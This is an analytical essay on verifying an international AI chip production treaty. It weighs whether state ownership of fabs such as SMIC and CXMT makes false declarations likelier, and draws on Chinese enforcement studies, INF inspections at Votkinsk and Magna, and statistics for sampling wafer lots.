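| Published company figures | The chipmaker | The exchange and securities regulator | 7 | 4 | Somewhat |

The third premise holds reasonably well for the sources in the bottom three rows, though much of their weakness would remain if the chipmakers were private. Foreign equipment makers are the only source that ranks in the top three for both independence and information, but each machine that China makes for itself reduces what they know.

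## Penalties when the state would be punishing itself

A government has little reason to punish a company for a lie the government ordered. The fourth premise of the argument from ownership, that a state won't punish misreporting that serves its interests, is therefore probably true, but about equally true of private and state-owned fabs. Ownership could matter more when a manager or a company lies for its own benefit. The state might then go easy on its own company, or impose a fine that it in effect pays to itself.

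### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters misreporting when

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *G* is what the decision-maker gains from the lie, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is what the decision-maker loses if that happens. Detection only counts here if it leads to punishment. If auditors notice half of all false figures and the regulator acts on one in five of those, *p* is 10 percent.

The manager, the company and the state each have their own gains and losses, so a penalty that deters one may not affect another. These invented figures show how large the loss would have to be for each:

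| Who decides | Gain from the lie | Chance of detection and punishment | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A promotion worth 2 million yuan | 10% | More than 20 million yuan |
| Company | 500 million yuan of extra profit | 20% | More than 2.5 billion yuan |
| State | A strategic advantage it values at 100 billion yuan | 25% | More than 400 billion yuan |

Managers are the easiest to deter, since few people would risk years in prison for a promotion. China increased the pressure on them in 2026. Its securities regulator told listed companies to take back executive pay tied to falsified results (Caixin, *China Orders Listed Firms to Claw Back Pay in Financial Fraud Crackdown*, 2026). The Communist Party and the State Council also revised their conduct rules for leaders of state-owned companies, in what Caixin's *China Needs More Than Rules to Curb SOE Corruption* (2026)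 calls the most significant update since 2009.

Companies are harder to deter with fines. Until a new securities law at the end of 2019, the most a Chinese listed company could be fined for a misstatement was 600,000 yuan (Xu and Wu, 2023, *The Consequences of Increasing Private Enforcement Intensity in Weak Institutional Environment*). That fine wouldn't have deterred the company in the table even if detection had been certain. The American fines for missing chemical reports are no better as deterrents.

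If the state orders a false declaration, the manager faces almost no risk of punishment at home for making it, and refusing could end the manager's career. A private manager might feel the same pressure, but the government would have to use licenses, loans or threats instead of choosing a replacement.

The manager's one remaining risk is that, if foreigners discover the lie, the government may blame the company and punish the manager to make its own denial more convincing. A manager who expects this might refuse the order, or at least keep a copy of it, which could later become evidence.

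### Where the fine goes

Suppose public bodies hold 36 percent of a chipmaker, and the government fines it 1 billion yuan for a false declaration. If the company's value falls by the amount of the fine, the public bodies lose 360 million yuan as shareholders, while the treasury collects the full 1 billion. The public sector as a whole gains 640 million yuan, all of it at the expense of private shareholders.

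With a public share *s* and a fine *F*, the public purse gains (1 − *s*) × *F*. The same fine would have these effects at real companies, if the funds that count as public contain only public money:

| Company | Public share | Loss to public shareholders (million yuan) | Net gain to the public purse (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chipmaker | 36% | 360 | 640 |
| SMIC | 23.3% | 233 | 767 |
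| CXMT | About 46% | 460 | 540 |
| SMIC South | About 61.5%, including public stakes held through SMIC | 615 | 385 |
| Fully state-owned company | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

The government breaks even on a fine only in the last row. In the other rows it makes money, and it makes the most where its stake is smallest. That gives it a small financial reason to punish SMIC. But a fine can't deter the government from ordering a lie, because the government doesn't lose money on the fine.

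The result changes if a city owns the 36 percent and the central treasury takes the fine. The city then loses 360 million yuan and gets none of it back, while the central government gains 1 billion. If the city was responsible for the false declaration, the fine is a real penalty, and Beijing has a financial reason to impose it. But at a 20 percent chance of detection, the city's expected loss is only 72 million yuan, and the jobs and taxes from hidden production could easily be worth more to it than that. Beijing could also cancel the penalty later by giving the city a larger grant.

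This matters more for CXMT than for SMIC. Hefei's public bodies supplied nearly all the money in the partnership that owns about 19.5 percent of CXMT, so a billion-yuan fine would cost them around 195 million yuan through that stake alone. The city of Beijing's identifiable investment companies own about 1 percent of SMIC, so the same fine on SMIC would cost them roughly 10 million yuan.

A company's value may also fall by much more than the fine. At a public share of 36 percent, the public purse loses money if the fall exceeds 2.8 times the fine. Falls of that size are plausible. Xu and Wu studied companies already facing penalties for misstatements when a court ordered the defendants in another case to pay investors more than 1 billion yuan. Over ten trading days, the companies' shares fell by an average of 14.6 percent more than market movements would explain. For a company worth 50 billion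 yuan, a fall that large would be 7.3 billion, of which public bodies holding 36 percent would lose 2.6 billion.

That estimate may not apply to other cases. When a later judgment awarded investors more than 2.4 billion yuan, the shares of similar companies didn't move significantly, perhaps because investors already expected large awards.

Court damages also avoid the circular payment, because the money goes to investors instead of the treasury. For nearly two decades, Chinese courts refused to hear investors' claims unless the authorities had already punished the company, so a lenient regulator also protected it from lawsuits. The Supreme People's Court formally dropped that condition in 2022, but investors can still sue only over losses, and secret chip sales might have been profitable for them.

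A chip treaty could keep the fine from returning to the state by sending the money to the inspectorate. The state would then lose *s* × *F*, which is 360 million yuan in the example and would be the full billion if the state owned the whole company. State ownership would then make the fine a stronger deterrent to the government, provided the government actually handed over the money.

### How China's securities regulator treats state-controlled companies

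The best evidence on whether China punishes its own companies less comes from the enforcement record of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which polices listed companies' accounts. Hou and Moore's *Player and Referee Roles Held Jointly* (2010) found that a larger state stake went with more enforcement actions for fraud among privatized companies, but fewer among companies that were still state-owned.

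Hou and Moore attribute the second result to political ties between the companies and the regulator. The effect weakened after March 2001, when new rules gave the regulator more power. But a low count could also mean that those companies committed less fraud.

*Selective enforcement of regulation* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) dealt with part of this problem by adjusting for how serious each violation was. The CSRC still punished state-owned companies less severely than private ones. It also punished them later, and was most lenient with those under the highest levels of government.

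The pattern was much the same among 2,108 sanctions against listed companies through 2015. Private companies received more sanctions and harsher ones, while companies under the central government fared best. The gap had narrowed by 2015, and the central government's companies may have fared best because they broke fewer rules.

Two studies try to estimate how many frauds the regulator missed. Li, Makaew and Winton, in *Cheating in China*, used enforcement records from 1990 to 2010, when the CSRC acted against 3.26 percent of companies in an average year for misreporting. Wang and colleagues used 21,848 annual observations of companies from 2007 to 2018, of which 832, or 3.8 percent, led to a penalty for fraud.

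| Effect of more state ownership | Li and colleagues, 1990–2010 | Wang and colleagues, 2007–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| On committing fraud | Less likely | More likely overall, but less likely in companies under the central government |
| On detection of a fraud | Less likely | Less likely, mainly in companies under local governments |

The studies reach different conclusions about whether state ownership makes companies more honest, but they all find that it protects those that cheat. This is the best support for the fourth premise, because lower detection directly reduces *p*. For example, if public ownership cut the chance of punishment from 20 to 12 percent, the loss needed to deter the company in the first table would rise from 2.5 billion yuan to about 4.2 billion.

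It is less clear how much of this applies to chipmakers. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that locally backed CXMT is a greater worry than centrally backed SMIC. Chen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since they found that firms under the central government received the lightest punishments. Their evidence is older, but it compares violations of similar severity, so it is hard to dismiss.

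Li and colleagues also found that companies in industries supported by China's five-year plans misreported less than others, and that the regulator was no less likely to catch them when they did. Easy access to funding probably explains why they misreported less, as it partly did for state-owned companies selling shares for the first time, so the result is weak evidence of how honestly a chipmaker would report to a treaty partner.

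Private companies can get protection too. Companies based in the birthplace of the CSRC's chair or vice chair committed more fraud, according to Li and colleagues, but the regulator caught them less often. Some officials also take bribes. In September 2026, a court sentenced former CSRC vice chairman Wang Jianjun to life in prison for accepting more than 93 million yuan, as reported in Caixin's *Former China Securities Regulator Sentenced to Life for $14 Million Graft* (2026). A private chipmaker could try to buy such leniency as easily as a state-owned one.

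State owners do punish managers for fraud that costs the state money. Before a reform that began in 2005, these owners couldn't trade their shares in listed companies, so a falling share price mattered less to them. *CEO accountability for corporate fraud* finds that the reform gave them stronger incentives to replace fraudulent managers, and Li and colleagues found less fraud at companies that had gone through it. State owners may well therefore tolerate false production figures if the state loses no money from them.

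### The Big Fund corruption cases

China punishes people in the chip industry very severely for stealing from the state. Its investigation of the Big Fund began in 2022 and reached managers, partners and the head of a company that the state had helped to finance:

| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | Former manager of the Big Fund | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Ding Wenwu | Former general manager of the Big Fund | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
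| Ren Kai | Vice president of Sino IC Capital, which manages the fund's first two phases | Under investigation from September 2022; no result public by early 2023 |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at a sub-fund | Under investigation from July 2022; no result public by early 2023 |
| Zhao Weiguo | Former chairman of the chipmaking group Tsinghua Unigroup, not a manager of the fund | Death sentence with a two-year reprieve, May 2025 |

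The Party expelled Lu on suspicion of taking bribes, embezzling public funds and abusing his position, according to Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China’s Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023). More than three years after the investigations began, Lu and Ding had not gone on trial, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026). The details on Ren and Wang come from the South China Morning Post.

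Zhao's verdict is the only one in the table. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) reported that a court convicted him of corruption and embezzlement. Courts normally reduce a death sentence with reprieve to life in prison if the prisoner commits no further crime during the reprieve.

Another case shows that the law treats the state as the victim. He Wenzhong, a former deputy general manager of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, received the same sentence as Zhao for taking more than 289 million yuan in bribes. The court ordered his illicit gains turned over to the state treasury, according to *Former tech group deputy manager sentenced for bribery in Hebei* (Cao, 2025).

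All these cases involve people accused or convicted of enriching themselves, usually at the state's expense, and none involves a false report to a foreign government. They are good evidence that China would punish a SMIC manager who hid wafers to sell the chips privately, because that manager would be stealing from the state as well as deceiving the inspectorate.

But the cases offer no reassurance about a manager who hides wafers because a ministry asked. If anything, they make that lie safer for the ministry, because a state that can imprison an executive for life can also frighten one who is thinking of refusing or of talking to an inspector. The state could do the same to a private executive, and the line between state and private business can be blurred, as it was for Zhao, who ran a business that mixed public and private money.

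The cases also show severe penalties don't guarantee obedience. If the allegations are true, several people responsible for the state's largest chip investment cheated it despite the risk of life in prison. They may have thought they were unlikely to be caught, and the alleged cheating did go undetected for years.

### Penalties the state can't pay back to itself

When a state wants its chipmakers to make false declarations, only outsiders can penalize it. The enforcement tools Scher and colleagues list include export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions, and visa bans. A visa ban would affect the managers and officials who sign false figures, and their government couldn't lift it, though it could compensate them. The stronger penalties fall on the whole country, and each has a serious weakness.

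**Chips and equipment.** Exporting countries could stop selling China AI chips, chipmaking machines or spare parts. But China is already under export controls, and threatening to withhold something it can't buy wouldn't deter it. China has also placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip it can get under license. The main things exporters could still threaten to withhold are older lithography machines and the foreign engineers who maintain them.

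A treaty could create more leverage by relaxing some controls first, so that China had something to lose. Service and spare parts would be better for this than new machines, which China would keep after a violation. But China might use the relaxation to build up its stocks, and a credible threat to cut supplies would give it another reason to make its own equipment. It can also retaliate. In 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of magnets and electronics need.

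**Treaty benefits.** Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. The other members could suspend these benefits after a violation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention imposed a similar penalty in 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Losing a vote is a mild penalty for a state willing to use such weapons, so the benefits would have to be worth much more than a vote.

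Vetoes are the main obstacle. The Scher proposal puts an Executive Council led by the United States and China in charge of the agreement. If a penalty needed the consent of both, either could block penalties against itself. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem. United Nations sanctions would return within 30 days of a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

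But automatic penalties make false accusations more dangerous. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries are in violation, and inspectors accuse 80 percent of the violators and 5 percent of the rest. They would accuse 16 guilty countries and 4 innocent ones, so one accusation in five would be wrong. The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with weapons programs that no longer existed, which shows how much harm such a mistake can do.

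The IAEA's template agreement handles this fairly well. Its board can act when inspectors can't verify that a country hasn't diverted nuclear material, and it doesn't need proof that the country has. But it must first give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board. A chip treaty could similarly begin with an extra inspection and suspend benefits only if the country refused or the figures still didn't match.

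**Money held abroad.** Each party could deposit money with a neutral country and lose it after a proven violation, and no vote at home could return it. The deposit would have to be very large, because at a 25 percent chance of detection, $10 billion would deter only a violation worth less than $2.5 billion to the state.

China might also refuse to hand over that much. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and China could reasonably fear that the holder would seize its deposit over Taiwan or trade and use the treaty as a pretext. A deposit is probably better suited to small violations with modest gains, such as late reports or missing records.

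Under matching relaxation, if one party exceeds its production limit, the other could raise its own. This requires no vote, works even if the parties don't trade with each other, and directly counters the motive for cheating, which is to get ahead.

Suppose a state gains *a* from each chip it hides and loses *b* from each extra chip its rival makes. If the rival adds *k* chips for every hidden chip it discovers, cheating doesn't pay when

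*p* × *k* × *b* > *a*.

If the state cares equally about its own chips and its rival's, *k* must be more than 2 when the chance of detection is 50 percent, and more than 4 when it is 25 percent. At 25 percent, a country caught hiding 50,000 chips would face more than 200,000 new ones on the other side. The response would do far more damage to the treaty than the violation did. The threat to respond this way might not be credible either, because a government that signed the treaty out of fear of advanced AI wouldn't want to build those chips.

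Matching can also escalate. In 2019, the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile forbidden by a treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles, and suspended its obligations under the treaty. Russia denied the accusation and suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended six months later. For chips, the threat to match is also lopsided, because the United States can buy more chips from Taiwan far more easily than China can expand its own advanced production.

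| Penalty | Who has to agree | Can the other side undo a mistake? | Probable force against China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and equipment | Exporting governments | Mostly, by resuming sales | Moderate, and falling as China replaces imports |
| Suspending treaty benefits | Depends on the voting rule | Yes | Depends on how much the treaty offers |
| Taking a deposit held abroad | The neutral holder | Yes, by repaying it | Low for large violations |
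| Matching relaxation | Only the other party | Only partly, once it has made the chips | High, but risky |

Suspending benefits looks like the best starting point because it can be proportionate and easy to reverse. Those benefits should include supplies and maintenance, which China would find hardest to replace. Matching relaxation is better kept for large violations backed by strong evidence.

All of these penalties can work when the state owns the fabs. State ownership could make some of them more effective, because damage to a chipmaker also damages the state's investment. If a loss of foreign maintenance cut SMIC's value by 100 billion yuan, its identifiable state shareholders would lose about 23 billion, and unlike a fine, that money would not return to the treasury. A government that wanted secret AI chips badly enough might still accept the loss.

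## Inspecting plants that belong to the treaty party

Penalties can only deter a state if someone can discover that its declaration is false. If foreign inspectors can count a fab's output themselves, they don't have to trust its records, and its ownership matters much less. The United States tried this at a state-owned Soviet missile factory, where American inspectors watched the gates day and night for more than two decades.

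The inspections worked fairly well, but they covered a product about as long as a bus at a plant that everyone knew about. Chips are much smaller, and a state might make some in an undeclared fab.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and which ended in 2019, banned medium-range missiles such as the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

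The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. They had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The most useful difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. The Soviet Union could have hidden a banned SS-20 in the canister of a legal SS-25, so its word that it had stopped making SS-20s was not enough.

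The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter at any hour but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history. Eight times a year, the Americans could also have a missile canister opened and look inside.

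In return, the United States opened a plant in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. The private company Hercules had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile there until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it was the only American defense plant the Soviets ever inspected continuously.

Both sides had the right to install much the same equipment, but what they installed differed greatly. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk while the Soviets had four at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner linked to a computer, and the Soviets used a long striped pole.

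| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Soviet state | Hercules, a private company |
| Products during the inspections | Legal missiles that resembled banned ones | Other rocket motors |
| Inspectors | Up to 30 Americans, including up to 23 contractors | Up to 30 from the Soviet Union, later Russia |
| X-ray machine | In use from March 1990 | None, by Soviet choice |
| Main difficulty | Soviet objections to the X-ray machine | Preparing a busy private plant |

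The INF inspections ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. By then, Americans were also monitoring Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range weapons. They stayed until START expired in December 2009.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, measured a missile's second stage through the wall of the railcar. The United States considered it essential, but Soviet officials had to approve its documents, safety and operating procedures. Nearly 21 months passed between the first inspections and the machine's regular use.

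The worst dispute, described in the Federation of American Scientists history, began on March 1, 1990. A railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. Soviet officials said they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready. The two sides left the railcar under constant watch in a building on the American compound while their governments discussed the dispute.

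On March 9, the plant's officials took the railcar away without a scan. The Americans photographed it and used their right to have the canister opened. Inspectors measured the railcars of two more missiles by hand but did not scan them, and those missiles left the same day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk. By the end of the month, the machine was scanning missiles under revised procedures. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point for the treaty.

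Inspectors' right to open canisters limited the damage because it gave them another way to check at least one of the three missiles. It would have been a weak check by itself. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year and five had been SS-20s, eight random openings would have had a 42 percent chance of finding at least one SS-20. If only one had been an SS-20, the chance would have been 10 percent.

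A chip treaty could discourage such delays by making production depend on inspection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production at any facility where monitoring isn't feasible or in place. A state that blocked a wafer counter would lose production every day it did so. But the rule would also give a rival a reason to keep objecting to the equipment, because each objection could keep a fab closed. The treaty would need a neutral technical panel to settle these disputes by a short deadline.

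### Whether ownership caused the difficulties

At Votkinsk, the plant and the government were hard to separate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, one official, Anatoly Tomilov, represented both the Soviet defense industry ministry and the plant in meetings with the inspectors. By the standards of nuclear accounting, that is very poor functional independence. The overlap barely weakened the inspectors' evidence, because they measured the railcars themselves, but it may have made the dispute harder to settle on site, since no separate regulator could tell the plant to cooperate.

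Magna had more ordinary problems. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the fenced area each week, and the government had to build a special exit road and train the company's employees in security. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the general in charge thanked Hercules for its cooperation "after a difficult start". Weekly meetings settled most of the minor issues that followed.

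Politicians worried more about espionage than about the company's rights. When the inspectors left, the Deseret News recalled that Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had feared trained Soviet intelligence agents would live near other defense companies. The United States first confined the inspectors to a 31-mile radius around their compound but later let them visit all of Utah's national parks with an escort.

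Ownership does not explain all the differences between the two plants. Votkinsk was still making missiles that looked like banned ones, while Magna had stopped making Pershing motors. The Americans also brought a far more complicated machine to Votkinsk than the Soviets brought to Magna. If Hercules had been making near-copies of the Pershing and the Soviets had wanted to X-ray them, there might have been a crisis at Magna too.

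Private ownership can make access harder, because a government can order its own factory to admit inspectors, while a private American company has constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Koplow, in *Arms Control Inspection*, argued that some arms-control inspections would need a warrant and that others could not happen in the United States at all. The Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996) concluded that the consent-or-warrant rule for chemical inspections complied with the Fourth Amendment. Hercules depended heavily on military contracts, so it presumably had little choice but to admit inspectors. A chipmaker with mostly commercial customers might resist for longer.

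### The same state without inspectors

While Americans were measuring railcars at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was hiding a large biological weapons program in other state-owned facilities. Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, was officially a civilian organization that made vaccines and other medical products. It did make some of these, but it also employed thousands of people to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

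The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1987, members were supposed to send each other yearly reports on their most secure laboratories and other relevant activities. The Soviet reports covered some of the facilities involved in its weapons program but did not disclose the program.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, did far more than the reports to expose the program when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with medical research, but their hosts denied that it had anything to do with weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

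Votkinsk and Biopreparat belonged to the same state, so state ownership alone can't explain why the declaration about Votkinsk was much more credible than the one about Biopreparat. Regular inspection is a better explanation, but probably not a complete one. Missiles are large and easy to recognize, while a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet leadership may also have had less interest in cheating on the missile treaty.

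Fabs are as hard to hide as missile plants, but one production line can make both smartphone processors and AI chips. Inspectors would therefore learn much less from a guided tour like those of 1991 than from a continuous count.

China's reports on civil plutonium show a different weakness of unenforceable declarations. In 1997, China and eight other countries agreed to publish yearly figures for their civil stocks through the IAEA. The arrangement is voluntary and doesn't require inspectors to check the figures.

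China's last report declared 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium as of the end of 2016. That is about five times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. China then stopped reporting while it was building reactors and a reprocessing plant that could produce much more plutonium, and it had not resumed as of 2025.

Nobody has shown that any of China's figures were false. China stopped reporting as its stock was becoming more important, and other countries had no right to demand another report. State ownership explains little here too, because public bodies also own most of the plutonium industry in France and Britain, and both countries kept reporting. A chip treaty should treat a missing declaration as a violation in itself, so that a state can't stay silent to avoid choosing between admitting its output and lying about it.

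### What inspectors could count at a fab

The INF inspectors were looking for an object that was easy to spot. At Magna, they only had to check cargo longer than 3.68 meters, a limit the two governments later lowered to 3.25 meters. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent but acknowledge that chips are harder to monitor because it is difficult to tell from the outside what they do.

The problem is worse because wafers are small. Fabs usually move them in sealed pods of 25. At 30 working dies per wafer, as in the invented fab at the start, one pod holds enough dies for 750 AI chips. If each chip is as powerful as an H100, that is about 47 times as many as the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. The pod would fit in the trunk of a car, so watching the gates for trucks would achieve little.

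Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the clean room, or at least control the points where wafers enter and leave it. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose physical inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims and isn't making or distributing chips without authorization.

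Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area as well as from its lithography machines. They also suggest examining a sample of chips partway through production. Together, these proposals suggest four useful counts:

| What to count | How | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
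| Wafer starts | Count blank wafers as they enter the line | Hidden production runs | The yield and the type of chip |
| Tools | List the machines and measure the floor area | Undeclared lines or exaggerated capacity | How much the fab uses the machines |
| Outgoing lots | Count and seal pods at the shipping dock | Understated wafer output | The number of working dies |
| Working dies | Retest a sample | A false yield | Wafers that never reach the test area |

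Inspectors would need to count the wafers a fab starts, ships and scraps, as well as those still in production. If a fab started 10,000 wafers and shipped 9,000, inspectors would have to find the other 1,000 among the unfinished or scrapped wafers. Because a wafer spends months in production, they would need a full inventory of unfinished wafers at the beginning and end of each reporting period. Otherwise, the fab could claim that missing wafers were still in production.

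A fab could also hide good dies among its rejects by setting its test equipment to fail them, reporting a low yield and recovering them later. Inspectors could retest a sample of the rejects and watch the fab destroy the rest. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for finished chips, which would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Tracking individual items would help too. Under START, American monitors recorded a unique identifier on each missile that left Votkinsk. Chipmakers already mark wafers with serial numbers, so inspectors could follow a particular wafer from the start of the line to the packaging plant without learning how the fab made it.

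The number of inspectors seems manageable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. If each had 30 resident inspectors, as at Votkinsk, the total would be under 600. Inspecting packaging plants and memory fabs would add to that total.

Scher and Thiergart think fab inspections could begin in less than a year, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says data center inspections could start almost immediately with current technology. The INF experience supports the idea that inspectors can start work quickly, since the first ones reached Votkinsk a month after the treaty took effect. But the delay to CargoScan suggests that new counting equipment could take considerably longer, especially if the host has to approve it.

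### Checking a sample of lots

Inspectors couldn't examine every wafer, but a random sample can reveal false records. A lot is a group of wafers that go through production together, often one pod of 25. Suppose a fab lists 100 lots and its records are false for 10 of them, perhaps describing AI chips as smartphone processors. If inspectors choose 20 lots at random and always recognize a false record, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one.

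If inspectors pick 20 lots at random from 100, of which 90 are honestly declared, the chance that the first is honestly declared is 90 in 100. If it is, the chance for the second is 89 in 99, then 88 in 98 for the third, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 9.5 percent chance that every lot in the sample is honestly declared.

With *N* lots, *D* false records and *n* checks, the general formula is

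chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a list of 100 lots, it gives these results:

| False records | 10 lots checked | 20 lots checked | 50 lots checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | Over 99% |

A small lie is much harder to find than a large one, and it can still matter for AI chips. One falsely declared lot a month, at 750 dies per lot, would supply 9,000 chips a year. However, if a fab did this every month, inspectors would draw a new sample each time. With 20 checks a month, they would have a 93 percent chance of catching it within a year.

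The same number of chips are easier to hide in a larger fab. If 10 of 400 listed lots were false, checking 20 would find at least one false lot only about 40 percent of the time. The inspectorate should therefore base its sample size on how many hidden chips would matter, rather than check the same number of lots at every fab.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they recognized a false record only half the time, their chance of success in the original example would fall from 90 to 66 percent. Such mistakes are a serious concern with disguised AI chips, which an inspector might have to identify from the pattern on an unfinished wafer.

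A false yield figure could be easier to catch. A fab that understated its yield, like the hypothetical one at the start, might misreport every lot. Carefully retesting a few lots would then expose the lie, if inspectors controlled the test equipment.

These figures all assume that the list is complete. If the fab left the 10 false lots off the list, inspectors could check all of the other 90 and find nothing wrong. They would need to compare the list with their own counts of wafers entering and leaving the fab, and with suppliers' records where they can get them.

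The inspectorate must also draw the sample itself, and the fab must not learn which lots were chosen until the inspectors control them. If the operator or the national authority chose the 20 lots, it could pick lots that had been declared accurately. If the list is complete and the draw is random and secret, the fab's ownership doesn't affect the calculation, since even an owner who can order staff to alter records can't change which wafers are in a sealed pod.

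The calculation doesn't help with a fab that the state hasn't declared. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing as the way to evade fab inspections, and Scher and Thiergart rely on intelligence agencies to find unregistered plants. They think that secretly building a whole chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that whistleblower programs might be enough to detect one. This is less reassuring when a country is learning to make its own chipmaking equipment than when it has to import it.

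### Whether state-owned fabs should get more inspections

Under the IAEA's rules, weaker functional independence can justify more inspection, and the same approach could work for fabs. For instance, inspectors might check 20 of every 100 lots as a baseline, and 35 at a fab that isn't clearly separate from its national authority. If five of the 100 records were false, the extra checks would raise the chance of finding at least one from 68 to 89 percent.

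A treaty could base this rule on separation or on ownership, but ownership would be a poor choice. A threshold of 50 percent public ownership would cover SMIC South and GlobalFoundries but not SMIC itself, and it might narrowly miss CXMT. A government with a stake just above the threshold could sell a few shares to avoid the rule and still keep its influence. A 20 percent threshold would cover SMIC's parent company but not Intel, and China could reasonably suspect that the United States had chosen the number for that reason.

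China would probably object to any rule that singled out state-owned companies, since the rule would mostly affect one side. Scher and colleagues recognize a similar risk at data centers. Their draft allows checks to vary with how sensitive a facility is and how likely it is to do AI work, but they warn that these differences could hurt the agreement if members saw them as unfair.

Even a rule with neutral wording can come to seem unfair. START let Russia monitor a private missile plant in Promontory, Utah, and let the United States monitor a Russian plant in Votkinsk. Russia lost its right in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile being monitored. Americans stayed at Votkinsk because Russia was still making missiles there. Russian officials complained that the monitoring had become one-sided, and the next treaty, New START, had no resident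 inspectors at missile plants.

The simplest alternative is to give inspectors the same access to all advanced fabs, regardless of who owns them. Chemical inspectors already work this way. According to the Department of Justice, their routine inspections cover declared facilities "both public and private". Equal access would spare negotiators an argument over what counts as state-owned. It would also protect against private companies misleading their governments or being pressured by them.

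Equal access wastes some effort. At 450 vehicles a week, about 300,000 would have gone in and out of the Magna plant over 13 years, and the inspectors there were looking for motors that Hercules had stopped making before they arrived. But the inspections at Magna helped make those at Votkinsk politically possible, so the wasted effort was well worth it for the United States.

Parties with equal inspection rights also don't have to use them equally. The Soviets could have installed an X-ray machine at Magna and decided not to. A chip treaty could similarly give each side the same number of visits and let each side use them at the plants it most suspected. The United States might use most of its visits on SMIC South, while China might concentrate on Intel or on a private fab with military customers. Neither side would have to accept a rule based on its companies being less trustworthy.

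The baseline number of checks could depend on what a fab makes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues for stronger assurance where an attack on a chip's integrity would do the most damage. The paper is mainly about tampering, but the same idea suits production counts. A seven-nanometer line that makes AI chips would get frequent checks whoever owned it, and a fab that makes only old automotive chips would get few. SMIC South would then face heavy inspection because of its products.

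The inspectorate could still add checks where separation is weak, as long as it judged every country by the same published criteria. One criterion could be whether the office that counts the chips also promotes the industry. This might lead to extra checks in Japan and the United States as well as in China, which would make the rule easier for the Chinese government to accept but less welcome to the US government.

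Taiwan may be the most difficult part of equal access. China could hardly accept inspectors at SMIC if nobody inspected TSMC. But TSMC's production methods are among the most valuable secrets in the industry, and Taiwan would have good reason to refuse inspectors from Beijing. Inspectors from neutral countries would be more acceptable, particularly if their work was limited to counting sealed pods and retesting dies. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades without treating Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan's disputed status wouldn't necessarily prevent chip inspections.
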